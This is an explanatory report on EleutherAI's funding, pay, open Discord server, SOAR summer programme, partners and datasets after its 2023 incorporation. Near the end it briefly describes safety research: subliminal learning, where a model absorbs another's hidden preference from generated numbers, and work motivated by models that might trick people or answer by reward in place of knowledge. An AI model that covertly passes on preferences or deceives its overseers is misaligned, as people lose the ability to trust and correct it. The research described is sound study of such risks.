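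Refusing the money also meant the institute could not compete on pay. Biderman earned $200,000 in 2024, and the lead engineer, Quentin Anthony, earned $125,000. Three other researchers and specialists received between about $104,000 and $112,000 including benefits. According to Siviq, the top salary was higher than at 89 per cent of similar nonprofits, but the companies that hired the institute's staff away paid three or four times as much. Tripling everybody's pay would have cost the institute nearly $6 million a year, about twice its income.

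A charity can partly make up for lower pay by offering work that people believe in. OpenAI did this in 2015, when nine of the ten researchers it approached accepted a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid. Ted Schmitt of the Allen Institute for AI, another nonprofit laboratory, told the Chronicle that his colleagues put the work ahead of the pay, but that this "only goes so far".

It is harder to find out who funds EleutherAI now than it was at the launch. The latest tax data, for 2024, omit donors' names. In December 2026, EleutherAI's home page listed 15 full- and part-time staff and several partners, including Hugging Face, but no funders. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face. If the sale goes through, any further gifts from Hugging Face would come from a subsidiary of a company with a much larger stake in how the AI industry develops.

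## What happened to the Discord server after 2023

When EleutherAI announced the institute in March 2023, it said it had "no intention of restricting access or hiding our research from the public". It repeated Biderman's description of EleutherAI as a research institute where anyone can wander in, listen to meetings and join the conversation. In December 2026 the Discord server was still public and the institute's main workplace. But by then paid staff did much of the work, and EleutherAI asked people who came to learn about AI research to mostly watch.

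### The promise in practice

EleutherAI has kept its promise about access, since the server is still public. It is harder to check whether any research is hidden, because outsiders can read only the public channels. In 2022, Phang and colleagues wrote that only a few channels, for administration and moderation, were private. EleutherAI now says it works "primarily" through the public server, which leaves room for work elsewhere. Some private work is probably unavoidable, because employers rarely discuss salaries in public and partner institutions have their own rules.

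EleutherAI says the server "does not strongly differentiate" between employees, volunteers and collaborators at other institutions. Volunteers can still argue with paid researchers in the channels where those researchers plan their projects.

The server had a recognisable inner circle long before EleutherAI had paid staff. EleutherAI's *FAQ*, preserved on an old copy of its website, described the volunteer group as having "a flat structure", but the same answer put Leahy in charge of general direction, Biderman of coordination, Gao of the Pile and Black of model training. Some core contributors' usernames also appeared in purple or green.

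### Why learners are asked to watch

The volunteers were already making this request to learners about two years before they incorporated. In the old FAQ, they called the server research-focused and "not an educational one". Beginners were welcome to lurk (read without posting) and to talk about subjects they knew, but the server was "not the place" for introductory material or basic questions. One answer in the FAQ is dated 27 October 2020. In another, the Pile is already out and GPT-Neo's release is still planned, so the text probably reached its final form in the first three months of 2021.

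The volunteers had too little work for beginners. On EleutherAI's *Get Involved*, a page from the same old site, they welcomed people of all experience levels but admitted to having "many more beginners than beginner-friendly tasks". They most needed people who could already build deep learning systems.

The wording has become somewhat stricter since then. In the *Eleuther FAQ*, a later, undated page, the organisers still encouraged newcomers to introduce themselves or write to project leaders, and sent people who wanted lessons to friendlier servers. The current home page has no such invitation. It describes a community that caters to researchers and asks learners to "primarily observe".

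The organisers did not always apply the rule strictly. When StellaAthena announced the institute on Reddit, a beginner in machine learning asked whether entry-level volunteers could help. "Definitely!" she replied, and told them to introduce themselves on the server. Another reader found the server intimidating, with more than 20,000 members and 3,000 of them online. Eric Hallahan told them to come in anyway. A third commenter said newcomers should look through the project ideas pinned in the channels, then lead one or follow someone who was already leading. That advice was easier for a confident programmer to act on than for a beginner, who might not know where to start.

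Members don't seem to have complained publicly that incorporation closed the server, although a few Reddit readers joked at the launch about a future "ClosedAI". The closest thing to a complaint is *creating a discord server for mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about early 2023. The poster set up a separate server for interpretability projects, and a reader asked why they didn't use EleutherAI's. Supporters of the new server replied that EleutherAI's was "nice" but that no such small projects were happening there and beginner questions weren't welcome.

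They had good reason to think people wanted such projects. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had turned many applicants away, and 46 people had made the same interpretability project there their first choice. The lack of stronger complaints is weak evidence that everyone was content, since unhappy members could have left quietly or complained on the server.

### A summer programme for new researchers

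In 2025 EleutherAI began to offer newcomers projects of their own. Members had noticed that the server had no way of introducing new volunteers to research, and they organised the first programme at short notice and without a budget. *Summer of Open Science*, the July announcement, invited applications until the 21st for a programme that ran through August and became known as the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR).

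The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. EleutherAI accepted 142 people for 12 projects, led by researchers from EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the safety research group Apart and elsewhere. Two projects stopped after the first week. At the end of the month, 99 of the 142 participants (70 per cent) were still active. That is a good result for unpaid online work, though a month is a short test. The organisers expected to keep a smaller share the following year.

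By May 2026, conference workshops had accepted at least four papers from the programme, on subjects including continuing a piece of piano music and compressing audio for language models. The four papers have 27 authors in total, and even if all 27 were participants, only about a quarter of those who finished the programme had a published paper by then. Other participants had produced a software package or a website, and a few more papers were under review.

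EleutherAI also reports that SOAR helped people find jobs and places on other programmes. One participant, a physicist, believed it had made the difference in winning a research fellowship. This is plausible, but the organisers chose which testimonials to publish, and nobody seems to have followed the more than 350 applicants they turned down, some of whom may have done just as well.

The second edition of EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, in 2026, ran for five weeks. The programme invites people with little research experience, but its projects demand a good deal of technical skill. Most ask for experience with the programming language Python. One project, on how AI models represent galaxies, calls for people who can write and debug research code and spare 20 to 30 hours a week. The programme suits programmers and students who are new to research. People still learning to program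 would struggle to get in, and on the server they mostly remain observers.

### Helping groups outside the server

Other organisations had already grown out of the collective. Tanishq Abraham founded MedARC to work on medical uses of AI, and OpenBioML grew out of members' attempts to reproduce AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The institute now deliberately helps outside groups. EleutherAI says its goal is to help researchers set their own agendas, not "to bring every promising group inside".

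EleutherAI offers grants, compute, technical help and fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, a charity accepts donations on behalf of a project without its own tax exemption and takes responsibility for how the project uses the money. Donors can deduct their gifts, and the project avoids the work and delay of founding a charity. EleutherAI could not have offered fiscal sponsorship as a volunteer collective because it had no legal status.

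EleutherAI supports groups such as the Data Provenance Initiative, whose volunteers trace where training datasets came from and which licences cover them, and UniverseTBD, which applies AI to astronomy. It also co-founded the EvalEval Coalition with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh to improve how researchers test AI systems and report the results. EleutherAI has passed on more than $1 million to community projects but doesn't give a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether a few groups received most of it.

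UniverseTBD researchers helped the server in return by mentoring SOAR projects in 2026, which gave newcomers work that EleutherAI's staff did not have to design or supervise.

### How many people take part

The published figures for the size of the community range from about a dozen to more than 20,000.

| Figure | Date | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20,000 members, 3,000 of them online | March 2023 | A commenter on Reddit |
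| More than 20 regular contributors doing research full-time | March 2023 | EleutherAI |
| "Hundreds" of volunteer researchers | February 2025 | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| 15 full- and part-time staff | December 2026 | EleutherAI |
| A dozen or so regular volunteers | December 2026 | EleutherAI |
| More than 150 community researchers | December 2026 | EleutherAI |
| More than 200 monthly active members | December 2026 | EleutherAI |

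These figures probably cover different groups of people. The core of staff and regular volunteers is about 27 people. The 150 community researchers must include people with looser ties, perhaps university collaborators, members of the groups that EleutherAI supports and summer participants, who numbered 142 in 2025 alone. The Chronicle's "hundreds" may refer to the same wider circle over a longer period.

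The figure of 200 monthly active members is harder to interpret because EleutherAI doesn't define "active". The server's 20,000 members include everyone who has joined and not left, while "active" most likely means people who post. If so, the gap between the two numbers mainly shows that most members don't post, and it doesn't show that the community shrank after 2023.

Nobody seems to have published comparable figures from before 2023. The best substitute is the author lists of the volunteers' largest projects. The Pile has 12 authors and GPT-NeoX-20B has 17. These lists leave out people who worked on other things, so the whole core was probably somewhat larger. Its size therefore seems not to have changed much. The main difference is that more than half of its members are now on the payroll.

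### Who does the work

The institute's larger projects now depend heavily on partners. One example is the Common Pile, a new training dataset that EleutherAI released with many collaborators in June 2025. It contains only text that is in the public domain or has a licence allowing this kind of use. The original Pile was still drawing criticism in 2024, when Proof News and Wired found that it contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, and some of the videos' creators accused AI companies and dataset builders of theft.

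EleutherAI (2025) put the size of the Common Pile at 8 terabytes, about nine times that of the Pile. To test whether openly licensed text was good enough, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as similar ones from the first two generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. LLaMA 2 was nearly two years old by then, so the Common Pile models were well behind the best available, but they showed that a developer could train a useful model without copying text whose owners had not agreed to it.

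Another partner was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In August 2025 the two institutes reported on a way to make downloadable models safer. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. The researchers instead removed text about certain dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, before training began. The resulting models were less able to give harmful information and about as good at other tasks. However, a user who already has the missing information can still give it to the model. To test this method, researchers need to control the training data and train models from the beginning, which EleutherAI had been doing since 2020.

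The SOAR project list has a similar mix of staff and outsiders on a smaller scale. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI led three of the nine interpretability projects in 2026 and co-led a fourth with a researcher at Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute. Outside researchers led the other five.

One of Paulo's projects is about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference, such as a liking for a particular animal, by training on numbers the other model produced. Participants train versions of Pythia whose original training text was in different orders, then test whether the order affects which preferences pass between them. Paulo provides the question, the models come from EleutherAI's earlier work, and one or two participants spend at least 15 hours a week on the experiments. In the collective, by contrast, newcomers usually had to find a project or propose one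 themselves.

### What became of alignment discussion

Alignment was a major topic on the server when the institute began. Huebner (2023) recalled in *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI* that the discussion started in a single channel and grew into "a whole host" of them. Members discussed both practical questions about language models and abstract ones, such as how to make ethical decisions in an infinite universe. One reading group worked through an introductory alignment course, and another invited researchers to present their interpretability papers. There was also an alignment channel for beginners, which made this part of the server more welcoming than the general rule would suggest.

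The institute planned to do more. In March 2023, Purohit told The NonProfit Times that he was especially excited about eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting what a model has learned even when its answers don't reflect it. He thought this would matter once models became capable enough to trick people.

In May 2026 the menu on EleutherAI's website still had a heading for alignment. By November EleutherAI had reorganised its research pages and put the related projects under "Safety", though its mission statement still mentions alignment. One of these projects, on behavioural safety, studies when a model's answer reflects its knowledge and when it reflects what training has rewarded, which is close to the problem that excited Purohit. The research headings do not include the more abstract questions, but members may still debate them on the server.

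Nobody seems to have published an account of the alignment channels since 2023, so it isn't clear how busy they are or who uses them. Search engines don't index Discord conversations, so the only way to find out is to join the server and read the channels.
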